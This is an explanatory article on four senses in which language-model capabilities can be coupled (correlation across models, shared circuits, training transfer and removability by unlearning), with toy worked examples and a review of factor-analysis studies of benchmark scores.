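# Four ways AI capabilities can be coupled: correlation across models, shared mechanism, transfer and removability

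## The four claims and how each is tested

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, can work out that 2 × 12 + 3 is 27. It can also continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", where a careless writer might put "is". Arithmetic and grammar are two of its capabilities, and a researcher who calls them coupled may mean any of four things:

- Models that are good at arithmetic tend to be good at grammar.
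- Inside a model, arithmetic and grammar run on some of the same parts.
- Training a model on arithmetic alone improves its grammar.
- Nobody can take the arithmetic out of a model without damaging its grammar.

The four claims are easy to confuse because, in everyday talk, each can be expressed as "the two go together". Correlation describes a population of models, shared mechanism a single trained model, transfer a training procedure, and removability a removal procedure. Each claim needs its own experiment, and evidence for one may not settle the other three.

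### Models, training and circuits

A language model predicts the next word of a text using a very large set of numbers called weights. It computes this prediction in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that each combine many inputs into one output.

Pretraining, the first and usually longest phase of training, adjusts a model's weights until the model predicts the next word well across a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which developers then train further. In fine-tuning on demonstrations, the model learns to imitate worked answers. A model that has learned to follow instructions this way is called an instruct model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. For a maths problem,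 the reward is often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

A capability is what a model can do on a defined class of tasks. Researchers measure it by the model's score on those tasks, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) lists several ways these scores mislead, including questions that leaked into the training text, errors in the answer key, and rewordings that change the score when they shouldn't.

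A circuit is a small subset of a model's components that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Ablation means disabling or overwriting components to see which behaviour changes.

### Correlation across models

Two capabilities, A and B, correlate across models when models in a stated population that score higher on A also tend to score higher on B. Testing this takes two scores for each model and a coefficient to summarise them, with no access to the models. Kearns used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the models rank in the same order on both tests, around 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Across 19 tasks from a public leaderboard of open models, the average coefficient for a pair of tasks was 0.64. It was 0.93 for two tasks that both require facts from a short list, but only 0.11 for a test of sports knowledge and a logic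 puzzle about liars.

Part of that average comes from model size. Models with more weights do better on almost everything, so scores on any two tests will correlate to some extent if the sample runs from small models to big ones. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted from model size alone, the average correlation fell to 0.48 and a few pairs turned slightly negative. The correlation between arithmetic and grammar therefore depends on which models are sampled, and it could be quite different among models of the same size.

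Kearns also doubts that language models form a stable population to sample from. Companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and models change so quickly that last year's sample may poorly represent this year's.

### Shared mechanism

Arithmetic and grammar share a mechanism within one model when both causally depend on some of the same internal components. Testing this requires intervening on the model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) treats a model as a network of nodes (its attention heads and MLP blocks) and edges, each carrying one node's output to a later node. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges.

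For grammar, they pair a clean input, "The keys on the cabinet", with a corrupted one, "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". They run the model on the clean input but overwrite every edge outside the proposed circuit with the value that it takes on the corrupted input. If the model still prefers "are" about as strongly as before, the circuit is faithful. To put a number on this, let b be the intact model's preference for "are" on the clean input, b′ its preference on the corrupted input, and m the preference that survives the overwriting. Then

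faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′).

With b = 4, b′ = −4 and m = 2, the circuit's faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full behaviour, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted input.

There are two common ways to compare a circuit for arithmetic with one for grammar. Circuit overlap is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either (the Jaccard index, or intersection over union). If each circuit has 100 edges and they share 20, the overlap is 20/180, or about 0.11. Cross-task faithfulness is how well the circuit found for one task reproduces the model's behaviour on another. It can be tested by keeping only the grammar circuit intact, giving the model sums, and applying the same faithfulness formula.

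Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, made both comparisons for this pair of capabilities in five open models. In Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, the circuit for short sums had a faithfulness of −0.01 on subject–verb agreement. The agreement circuit scored 0.24 on the sums, compared with 0.60 for the arithmetic circuit. Circuits for three other language tasks, on sentence structure, pronouns and the categories of things, scored between 0.20 and 0.29 on the same sums. A few all-purpose connections that nearly every task needs would explain this modest sharing better than a special link between sums and verbs. Kisako and colleagues suspect that such connections exist, and they caution that low overlap does not by itself show that two mechanisms are independent.

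The measured overlap also depends on how finely the model is divided. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small. Every pair of circuits overlapped by at least 0.25 when counted in nodes, but often by only 0.05 to 0.15 when counted in edges. This makes a high figure from a single study hard to interpret. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports on two tasks that look unrelated, working out who received a gift and recalling the colour of an object. In a larger version of GPT-2, the two tasks had 25 of 32 attention heads in common, or 78%. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick counted only heads, and only the most important 2% for each task. They say they have no exact solution for quantifying overlap.

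The definition of the task also affects whether circuits are shared. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) covers 136 pairs of variants of the same task, and each variant's circuit stayed faithful on the other variant in only 43 of them. Since even two variants of one task can fail to share a circuit, the lack of a shared circuit between arithmetic and grammar is weaker evidence that the two are separate.

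### Transfer

Transfer is the change in B when a model trains on A alone, and it can be positive, zero or negative. Researchers measure it by testing the model on B, training it on A, and testing it on B again.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, measured transfer in Qwen3-4B-Base by using reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. Training on logic puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, raised the model's score on a maths benchmark from 36.4% to 60.6%, or 24.2 points. Training on maths raised its score on the logic puzzles from 21.3% to 30.3%, or 9.0 points. Small differences between such figures mean little, because the first maths scores in the four training runs ranged from 36.4% to 41.8% even though all four began from the same model. The 15.2-point gap between the two transfers is much larger than that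 5.4-point spread.

Oddly, training on maths itself added only 25.7 points in maths, hardly more than the 24 points added by training on logic puzzles. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's pretraining data included a lot of maths, and that reinforcement learning on almost anything brings out what it learned. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly reports that maths, code and science gain from training in other domains while logic, simulation and tabular tasks gain little, and offers much the same explanation. If this explanation is right, a good part of the 24-point gain depends on this model's pretraining and would not carry over to a model pretrained on different data.

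*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the result can depend on the starting model and the training data. Li and colleagues trained the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems. The base model's score on a maths benchmark fell from 56.4 to 50.8, while the instruct model's rose from 69.0 to 72.0. Part of the fall may not reflect a loss of maths ability. They found that the base model had picked up a rigid answer format from the code data, which made it harder to extract its answers to other questions.

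They also trained the base model on each of two maths datasets and tested its programming. The average programming score fell from 67.5 to 60.6 with the first dataset and to 29.6 with the second, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The smaller drop averages a 12-point rise on one programming benchmark and a 26-point fall on the other, so "maths training hurts coding" is true of the averages but not of every benchmark.

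The training method can also change whether transfer is positive or negative. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model on the same maths problems using different methods. Its average score on four benchmarks that need little reasoning rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with reinforcement learning, but fell to 21.1 with fine-tuning on step-by-step demonstrations.

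### Removability

Removability is how far a stated method can reduce A before B suffers. These methods, called unlearning, change a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills while keeping the rest. Most methods can remove more if they are allowed to do more damage, so a single number can't describe the outcome. Researchers therefore run a method at several strengths and plot the damage to what the model should keep against the loss of what it should forget. This curve is called the retain–forget trade-off.

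Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, measured such curves for biology. They trained six small models on the same Wikipedia text, but varied the training so that some models kept biology more separate from everything else. Then they applied three unlearning methods to each model and measured how much worse it became at predicting biology articles and other articles. They compared the models at the same amount of forgetting. Under two of the methods, damage to other knowledge was roughly four times as large in the least separated model as in the best-separated ones. Under the third, it was only 1.3 times as large, and the error bars overlapped.

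The choice of method mattered more than the choice of model. A method that steers the model's internal activity on biology text in random directions did about a hundred times less damage to other knowledge than one that pushes the weights away from their original values. So whether biology can be removed from a model depends on which edits are allowed. It also depends on what counts as removal, because a method may only suppress a capability, hiding it from the model's output while the parts that support it remain.

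### Direction, and what each claim is good for

Correlation and circuit overlap are symmetric, but cross-task faithfulness can differ by direction. Hanna and colleagues found a node overlap of 0.58 between the circuit for naming a thing's category (diamonds are gems) and the circuit for matching a capital to its country. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. This is probably because the category circuit was much larger, so such an asymmetry need not mean that one capability depends on the other.

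Transfer runs from one capability to another, and its effect can be positive in one direction and negative in the other. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026), reinforcement learning on maths raised a small model's question-answering score from 38.9 to 47.3, but training on question answering afterwards slightly lowered its maths score, from 48.1 to 47.6. The imbalance was stronger in a second model, where question-answering training clearly harmed maths, while maths training in the reverse order left question answering largely stable.

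Removability also has a direction. Solving a maths word problem requires both reading and calculation. A method could in principle remove a model's ability to calculate and leave its reading intact, but removing its ability to read would also remove its ability to solve word problems.

Different goals require different claims. Someone who wants to forecast one ability from another needs only correlation. Kearns describes work by Ruan and colleagues, who used the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to predict performance on harder tasks, more accurately than forecasts from computing power or model size. They did not have to look inside any model, but the forecast assumes that the next model will resemble the earlier ones. A developer choosing training data needs to know about transfer for the model and method they are using.

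To judge how much useful ability would be lost by removing a dangerous one, a developer needs the retain–forget curve for the model in question, under a removal method that is actually available. A correlation across models is not a substitute. Suppose that scores in virology and ordinary medicine correlate at 0.9. That might be only because bigger models have absorbed more of both, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much medicine would be lost with the virology. A low correlation would be no more reassuring, since the two abilities could still depend on the same parts of the model being edited.

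## A three-weight model that shows how the four claims differ

In a model with three weights, w1, w2 and w3, any one of the four claims can be true while others are false. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration. A capability is a score that adds or subtracts some of the weights, and removing the capability means bringing its score to 0. A training step of size 0.1 changes each weight by 0.1 times its effect on the score, so a weight that counts once goes up by 0.1, a weight that counts twice goes up by 0.2, and a weight that counts negatively goes down.

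### Correlation with nothing shared

Let A = w1 and B = w3. Suppose that the models in a population differ in a common budget c, such as the amount of training data, and that each weight equals c plus some independent noise of its own. Across the population, c has a variance of 4 and each noise term a variance of 1. A and B then each have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. Their covariance is 4, because the budget is all that they have in common. Since the two variances are equal, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is

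covariance / variance = 4/5 = 0.8.

Virology and ordinary medicine fit this case if bigger models have simply absorbed more of both. Within each model, A and B use different weights. Training on A raises w1 and does nothing for B. Setting w1 to 0 removes A completely and leaves B unchanged. Among models with the same budget, only the independent noise varies, so the correlation between A and B is 0.

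### Shared weights with no correlation and no transfer

Now let A = w1 + w2 and B = w1 − w2. Both capabilities depend on the same two weights, so their circuit overlap is 2/2, or 1. If w1 and w2 vary independently across models with the same variance v, the covariance of A and B is v − v = 0, so their correlation is also 0. A researcher who looked only at the correlation between benchmark scores would find no sign that A and B depend on the same weights.

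Transfer is also zero. A training step on A adds 0.1 to both weights, which raises A by 0.2 and changes B by 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

As with biology, whether A can be removed without losing B depends on the method. Suppose a model has w1 = 2 and w2 = 1, so that A = 3 and B = 1. Subtracting 1.5 from both weights leaves them at 0.5 and −0.5, which brings A to 0 and keeps B at 1. But if the only edit allowed is to switch weights off, as in an ablation, then switching off w1 leaves A at 1 and switching off w2 leaves it at 2. Switching off both brings A to 0 but also brings B to 0, so this method can't remove A without also removing B.

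A change of sign makes transfer negative. If A = w1 + w2 and B = w3 − w2, the same training step on A raises A by 0.2 and lowers B by 0.1. Freezing w2 during training prevents the loss in B, but A then gains only 0.1. Something similar seems to happen in real language models. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) covers 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, such as sentiment analysis and translation. Fine-tuning on one task generally hurt the other, and the damage tended to be greater where the two tasks shared more causally important components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning recovered part of the loss. This is better evidence than the association across pairs that shared components contribute to the damage, but because the recovery was only partial, something else must also have contributed.

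### Partial sharing, and what counts as removal

Most real cases probably lie between full sharing and none. Let A = w1 + w2 and B = w2 + w3, with all three weights set to 1, so both scores are 2. A and B share one of the three weights, w2, so the overlap is 1/3. A training step on A raises A by 0.2 and B by 0.1, so transfer is positive.

Even so, A and B need not correlate across models. Suppose each developer has a fixed total k to divide between w1 and w3, so that w3 = k − w1 in every model. Suppose also that w2 varies independently of w1, with the same variance v. The common weight w2 then contributes +v to the covariance of A and B, and the trade-off between w1 and w3 contributes −v. The correlation is therefore 0, even though training any of these models on A would improve B.

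There are several ways to bring A to 0, with different consequences:

| Edit | Weights afterwards | A | B | A if w1 is then switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Set w1 and w2 to 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set w1 to −1 | −1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Set w1 and w2 to 0, raise w3 to 2 | 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Setting w1 and w2 to 0 halves B. Setting w1 to −1 leaves B intact, but it is doubtful that this removes A, because w2 still adds 1 to A's score and w1 only cancels it. Setting w1 to 0 would restore half of A, so that half was only suppressed. The last edit avoids both problems by shifting B's score onto a weight that A doesn't use. A developer who tested only the two scores could not distinguish this last edit from the one that sets w1 to −1.

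Relearning wouldn't distinguish them here either. After any of the three edits, each training step on A restores 0.2, so A is back at 2 after ten steps.

### When one capability depends on another

In a maths word problem, good reading can't make up for an inability to calculate, so a minimum models the score better than a sum. Let A = w1 + w2 stand for reading, s = w3 for calculation, and B = min(A, s) for the score on word problems. With w1 = w2 = 1 and w3 = 3, A and B are both 2.

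Any edit that brings A to 0 also brings B to 0. Setting w1 to −1 no longer removes A alone, because B now depends on A's total rather than on one of the weights that make it up. B can still be removed without A, since setting w3 to 0 brings B to 0 and leaves A at 2.

Transfer depends on which of the two skills limits B. The first five training steps on A raise both A and B from 2 to 3. The sixth raises A to 3.2, but B stays at 3 because calculation now limits it. The correlation also depends on which skill is weaker. In a population where reading is always weaker, B equals A and the correlation is 1. Where calculation is always weaker, B equals s, and the correlation is 0 if the two skills vary independently. The correlation could therefore be very different in a population of weak models and a population of strong ones, even though the dependence is the same.

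### Transfer as a product of gradients

The transfer results so far follow from one rule. The gradient of a capability lists how much its score changes per unit of change in each weight. With partial sharing, A = w1 + w2 has the gradient (1, 1, 0) and B = w2 + w3 has (0, 1, 1). The inner product of two gradients multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, which here gives 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. For a small training step on A,

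change in B ≈ step size × (gradient of A · gradient of B).

With a step of 0.1 the change is 0.1, as found above. For A = w1 + w2 and B = w1 − w2, the inner product is 1 − 1 = 0, and for B = w3 − w2 it is −1.

In a real model, researchers usually take gradients of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so a positive inner product means that training on A also lowers the loss on B. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used this to check whether a training step would raise a network's loss on tasks it had learned earlier. Before each step, they use stored examples to compute each earlier task's gradient and take its inner product with the new task's gradient. If any product is negative, they replace the step with the closest one that gives no negative products.

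They tried this on 20 tasks, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, an ordinary network averaged 0.53 accuracy across the tasks, and the checked network averaged 0.86. The checked network's accuracy on earlier tasks also rose by 0.05 on average after it trained on later ones. The check therefore allows positive transfer as well as preventing harm. It assumes that the loss is close to linear over one step and that the stored examples represent the old task well.

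*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines transfer between two examples as a positive inner product of their loss gradients, and interference as a negative one. The more weights two examples share, the greater the potential for both. This fits the three-weight model, where a shared weight could help B, hurt it, or have its effect cancelled by another weight.

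Transfer can be lopsided, as Yang and colleagues found between logic puzzles and maths, without any one-way dependence and even though the inner product is the same in both directions. A third capability, C = A + B = w1 + 2w2 + w3, has the gradient (1, 2, 1), and its inner product with A's gradient is 3. A step of 0.1 on A therefore raises C by 0.3, and the same step on C raises A by 0.3. However, the step on A raises A itself by only 0.2, while the step on C raises C by 0.6. So C gains 1.5 points for each point that training on A adds to A, but A gains only 0.5 for each point that training on C adds to C. Benchmarks add a further distortion, because the same fall in loss may raise the score by many points on one test and few on another.

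### When A can go without damage

Gradients also show when there is a direction in which A falls and B stays constant. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, give a recipe for finding one, although they devised it for training on several tasks at once. When two gradients have a negative inner product, they subtract from each the part that lies along the other:

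new gradient = g1 − (g1 · g2 / |g2|²) g2,

where |g2|² is the inner product of g2 with itself.

In the partial-sharing model, reducing A means moving along (−1, −1, 0), whose inner product with B's gradient is −1. Since |g2|² is 2, the recipe adds half of (0, 1, 1) and gives (−1, −0.5, 0.5). Moving 4/3 of the way along this direction takes the weights from (1, 1, 1) to (−1/3, 1/3, 5/3). A is then 0 and B is still 2. Most of B, 5/3 of the 2 points, now comes from w3, and w1 cancels the 1/3 of a point that w2 still adds to A.

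Checking capabilities one at a time isn't enough when a developer wants to keep several. Suppose a developer wants to remove A but keep both B = 2 and C = 4. The edit just described removes A and keeps B, and the weights (−1, 1, 3) give A = 0 and keep C = 4. But A = C − B, so keeping both B and C fixes A at 2, and no edit that keeps both can remove A.

The general condition depends on the span of the retained gradients, which is the set of all sums of their multiples. Here A's gradient is C's minus B's, so it lies in the span. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small update leaves the loss on all retained examples unchanged, to first order, if and only if it is orthogonal to that span (its inner product with every retained gradient is 0). Such an update can reduce the capability to be removed unless that capability's gradient lies entirely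 inside the span. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses projections onto subspaces spanned by the other tasks' gradients.

A model with billions of weights has billions of directions, and each retained gradient rules out at most one, but there is also a great deal to retain. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) requires one protected direction for every combination of training example and output class, and its experiments with handwritten digits store only 200 gradients per task to save memory. In practice, these methods protect a sample of what the model should keep, so they don't guarantee that it will keep abilities the sample doesn't represent.

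Room can also run out as deletions accumulate. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) protect earlier deletions from later ones by blocking changes along the directions the deleted material used in each layer. Every request adds blocked directions, and a layer can't change once all its directions are blocked. A new request also makes no progress in a layer where the material to be deleted lies within the blocked directions, even if other directions are free.

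Results from real models suggest that projection improves general usefulness but sometimes weakens forgetting. Zhou and colleagues added their projection to existing unlearning methods in 72 combinations of model, method and amount to forget. General usefulness improved in 62 of them, and forgetting got worse in 21. In a test on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, one method without projection had left a model at about 25% on both the hazardous questions and a general-knowledge test, roughly the score from guessing among four options. With projection, the general score recovered to 55%, but the hazardous score also rose to 38%. The original method had apparently lowered the hazardous score by damaging the model as a whole, so that low score was not evidence that it had removed only the hazardous knowledge.

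### What nonlinearity changes

In a model built only from sums, the gradients are the same everywhere, so these results hold for steps of any size. In a real network, the gradients change as the weights move. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) writes the change in another task's loss as the inner-product term plus a remainder that grows with the square of the step size. Suppose A = w1 and B = w3 − w1², starting from w1 = 0. The inner product of their gradients is 0 there, so the inner-product term alone predicts no change in B. But raising w1 by 0.1 lowers B by 0.01, and raising it by 1, ten times as far, lowers B by 1, a hundred times as much.

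Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients do little damage in training on their own, but become a problem when combined with high curvature and a large difference in gradient size. If the loss curves sharply upwards, the first-order estimate overstates the gain on the task with the larger gradient and understates the harm to the other.

The span condition has the same limit. If B = min(A, s) as before, but now A = 4 and s = 3, calculation is the bottleneck and the two gradients have an inner product of 0. A can fall to 3 without reducing B, but below 3, B falls with it. A developer who checked the gradients only at the start would expect to remove A without reducing B, but would end up with both capabilities at 0. The condition therefore has to be checked again as A falls, because passing it at one point doesn't show that A can reach 0 without reducing B.

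Whether training A changes B also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a widely used optimiser, gives each weight its own step size. If A = w1 + w2 and B = w1 − w2, equal steps on both weights leave B unchanged, but a step of 0.1 on w1 and 0.05 on w2 raises B by 0.05. Zhou and colleagues therefore build Adam's scaling into their inner product. Belieni and colleagues apply their projection before Adam rescales the step, and list this as one reason their protection is only approximate.

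## Benchmark scores that rise together across models

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others because all the tests draw on one general ability. Across a large collection of language models, almost any two benchmarks also correlate positively. Since 2023, researchers have used factor analysis, a method that grew out of Spearman's work, to study how many dimensions are needed to describe the scores. Several report a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in many test scores across models. A general factor does not establish that each model uses the same abilities across the tests, although some of these researchers take it as a sign that it does.

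### From a table of scores to factors

The analysis begins with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. From this table, the researcher computes the correlation between every pair of tests. Suppose that three tests give these invented values:

| | Arithmetic | Grammar | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Grammar | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| History | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

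A factor is an unobserved quantity that could explain this correlation matrix. In the simplest version, a model's score on each test is a multiple of the factor plus some noise that affects only that test. The multiple is the test's loading. If all scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Multiplying arithmetic's two correlations and dividing by the third cancels the loadings of grammar and history, and leaves the square of arithmetic's own loading:

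0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81.

The loadings are therefore 0.9 for arithmetic, 0.8 for grammar and 0.7 for history. The squared loading is also the share of a test's variance that the factor explains, which is 81% for arithmetic, 64% for grammar and 49% for history, or 65% on average. The rest of the variance comes from things particular to each test, such as a confusing answer format.

Many studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. As Kearns points out, it makes no allowance for noise that affects only one test. In the example, the first principal component explains 76% of the variance. Some factor analysts instead report how much of the tests' common variance the factor explains, which here is 100%. Studies can therefore report 65%, 76% or 100% for the same three correlations. A similar difference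 in method probably explains two figures in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024), a study of how well models handle Danish. The first principal component explained 75% of the variance across eight tests, but the figure for one factor in the abstract is 95%.

Four or more tests may need more than one factor. Suppose two language tests correlate at 0.8, two maths tests also correlate at 0.8, and each language test correlates with each maths test at 0.4. One factor cannot produce these correlations. A language factor and a maths factor can, if they correlate at 0.5, and each then explains 40% of the variance. But a general factor for all four tests plus a narrower one for each subject fits exactly as well. The first principal component, which weights the four tests equally, explains 65% of the variance. So one researcher could report two equal abilities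 and another a single dominant dimension from the same correlations.

The researcher also has to decide how many factors to keep. A common rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size.

### From three factors to one

The earliest of these studies dates from the time of GPT-3. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. They kept three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. Comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights in the model, reasoning at 0.51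 and language modelling at 0.49.

They concluded that the capabilities of language models are not monolithic, but the same data would also support a single dominant dimension. The 27 tasks correlate at 0.56 on average, so a plain average of the standardised scores captures (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or 58%, of the variance, and the first principal component must capture at least as much. The three factors also correlate with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51, much like the language and maths factors in the example above.

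Twenty-nine models is also a small sample for factor analysis, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, although a second, Bayesian method produced nearly the same groups of tasks. The reasoning factor depends largely on the two strongest versions of InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 standard deviations above the mean, and no other model scored above 1.04. They account for nearly four-fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the analysis might not have found a separate reasoning factor without them.

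Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used many more models, taken from the public leaderboard that Kearns later used. By Kearns's account, they removed redundant models, which cut the number from 3,862 to 591, and the tests correlated at 0.73 on average. They had hoped to find the abilities named in a standard theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but a statistical model based on those abilities did not fit acceptably. The statistical model that did fit had a general factor, on which every test loaded heavily (0.81 on average), and a second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. Model size accounted for only a quarter of the differences between language models on this factor.

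A year later, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) restricted its main sample to 77 base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that a developer builds in much the same way at several sizes. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in benchmark scores, and the first three explained about 97%. The first component is roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second gives most weight to maths and programming, and the third to programming.

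A single factor also explains most of the variance in scores on more recent leaderboards. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

They see this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. Their own tests, adapted from neuropsychology, give this view some support. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, barely correlated with that average (0.09). Ten models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely. Still, adding a dozen such puzzles to the ten benchmarks would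 probably produce a second factor, even if the models stayed the same.

### Is the general factor just model size?

Kearns suspects that the general factor is mostly a proxy for scale. He tested this by analyzing 4,395 models' scores on 19 tasks, keeping five factors. In the standard analysis, the first factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and 15 of the 19 tasks loaded more heavily on it than on any other factor. Model size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on this first factor.

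He then made two changes. One was to let model size influence the factors directly. The other was to rescale the scores, replacing each one with

log[(score − guessing rate) / (1 − score)].

This stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range. On a test with two options, where guessing scores 50%, a rise from 70% to 75% counts as about 0.4, while a rise from 90% to 95% counts as about 0.8. With both changes in place, two large factors replaced the dominant one, with 41% and 36% of the common variance, and a third had 14%. Kearns concludes that model size had created the illusion of a general factor.

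His own comparison undermines that conclusion. When he rescaled the scores but left model size out, he obtained almost the same factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. Rescaling alone was therefore enough to split the general factor. Model size still accounted for 38% of the differences between models on the first new factor and 55% on the second. Since both factors rise with size, they very likely correlate with each other, so the data could contain a general dimension that doesn't appear as a separate factor.

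The new factors are easier to interpret than the old one. The first loads most heavily on simple tasks such as counting objects, and starts to rise at smaller model sizes than the others. The second loads mainly on sarcasm and judgements of cause, and rises later but more steeply. The third loads mainly on tasks such as tracking objects through a series of swaps, and appears mostly in the largest models. But Kearns chose the labels after seeing the results, and he lists as a limitation that he didn't test factors specified in advance.

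Much of the disagreement over whether there is one factor or several comes from how the studies analyzed their data. Ruan and colleagues reported principal components, the first of which captures as much of the variance as possible. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors so that each would match a distinct group of tasks, which spreads the variance across the factors. The raw correlations in the two studies may have been similar.

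### Why the scores might correlate

Burnell and colleagues found that question answering, summarisation and sentiment analysis loaded on the same factor, and inferred that these tasks appear to rely on the same underlying ability. That is a claim about shared mechanism, and correlations across models can't establish it because at least three different explanations would produce the same correlations.

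**Common scale and data.** Some models have more weights and more training text than others, and this improves most of their scores at once. In the three-weight model, a common budget produced a correlation of 0.8 between capabilities that shared nothing. Real models offer good evidence that scale has this effect. Ruan and colleagues estimated the computing power used in training as

6 × number of weights × amount of training text,

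with the text counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Within each family, the logarithm of this figure accounted for more than 90% of the differences between models on the first principal component.

The formula also shows why removing the effect of model size is not enough. If two models each have 8 billion weights but one trained on ten times as much text, that model used ten times the computing power and will probably do better on almost everything. Removing the effect of size from Kearns's data lowered the average correlation by only a quarter, and the strength of the largest dimension by about a fifth. The remaining correlation could reflect differences in the amount of text, its quality or the later stages of training, so it is weak evidence that the tasks share parts of the model.

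**Sampling.** Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist and critic of Spearman, showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. Suppose that the mind contains N small, independent elements, each with the same variance v, and that a test score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. Test A uses a random share p of them and test B a random share q. The variances of the two scores are then pNv and qNv. On average the tests have pqN elements in common, so their covariance is pqNv, and

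correlation = pqNv / √(pNv × qNv) = √(pq).

Two tests that each use half of the elements correlate at 0.5, and two that use 90% and 40% correlate at 0.6. Because the correlation √(pq) is the product of √p and √q, a factor analysis of many such tests would produce one general factor with √p and √q as loadings. These loadings would show only what share of the elements each test uses.

In a language model, the elements might be attention heads or groups of neurons. Under this explanation, the tests share mechanisms, but no single mechanism serves them all. We can't tell from the correlation how much they share, because the elements themselves may improve with scale. If they do, even tests that use entirely different elements would correlate.

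**Mutualism.** In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities begin as separate and become correlated because each helps the others grow. A child who reads well learns more arithmetic from books, and learning arithmetic may in turn make some books easier to read. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at its own potential plus a fraction m of the other's final level:

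A = a + mB and B = b + mA.

Solving the two equations gives A = (a + mb)/(1 − m²) and B = (b + ma)/(1 − m²). If the potentials a and b vary independently and equally across individuals, the correlation between A and B is

2m / (1 + m²).

With m = 0.5 this is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Something similar could happen in pretraining, where a model that gets better at parsing sentences may then learn more from a maths text. The benchmark studies do not test this, because they measure each model only once, after training.

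All three explanations can produce the same correlation of 0.8, but they differ on what the two abilities share and what would happen if only A improved.

| Explanation | What makes the correlation 0.8 | Parts in common | Gain in B for each point gained in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common scale | Scale has four times the variance of the noise in each score | None | 0 |
| Sampling | Each test uses 80% of the elements | Two-thirds of the elements that either test uses | 0.8 |
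| Mutualism | Each ability adds half of its level to the other | None | 0.5 |

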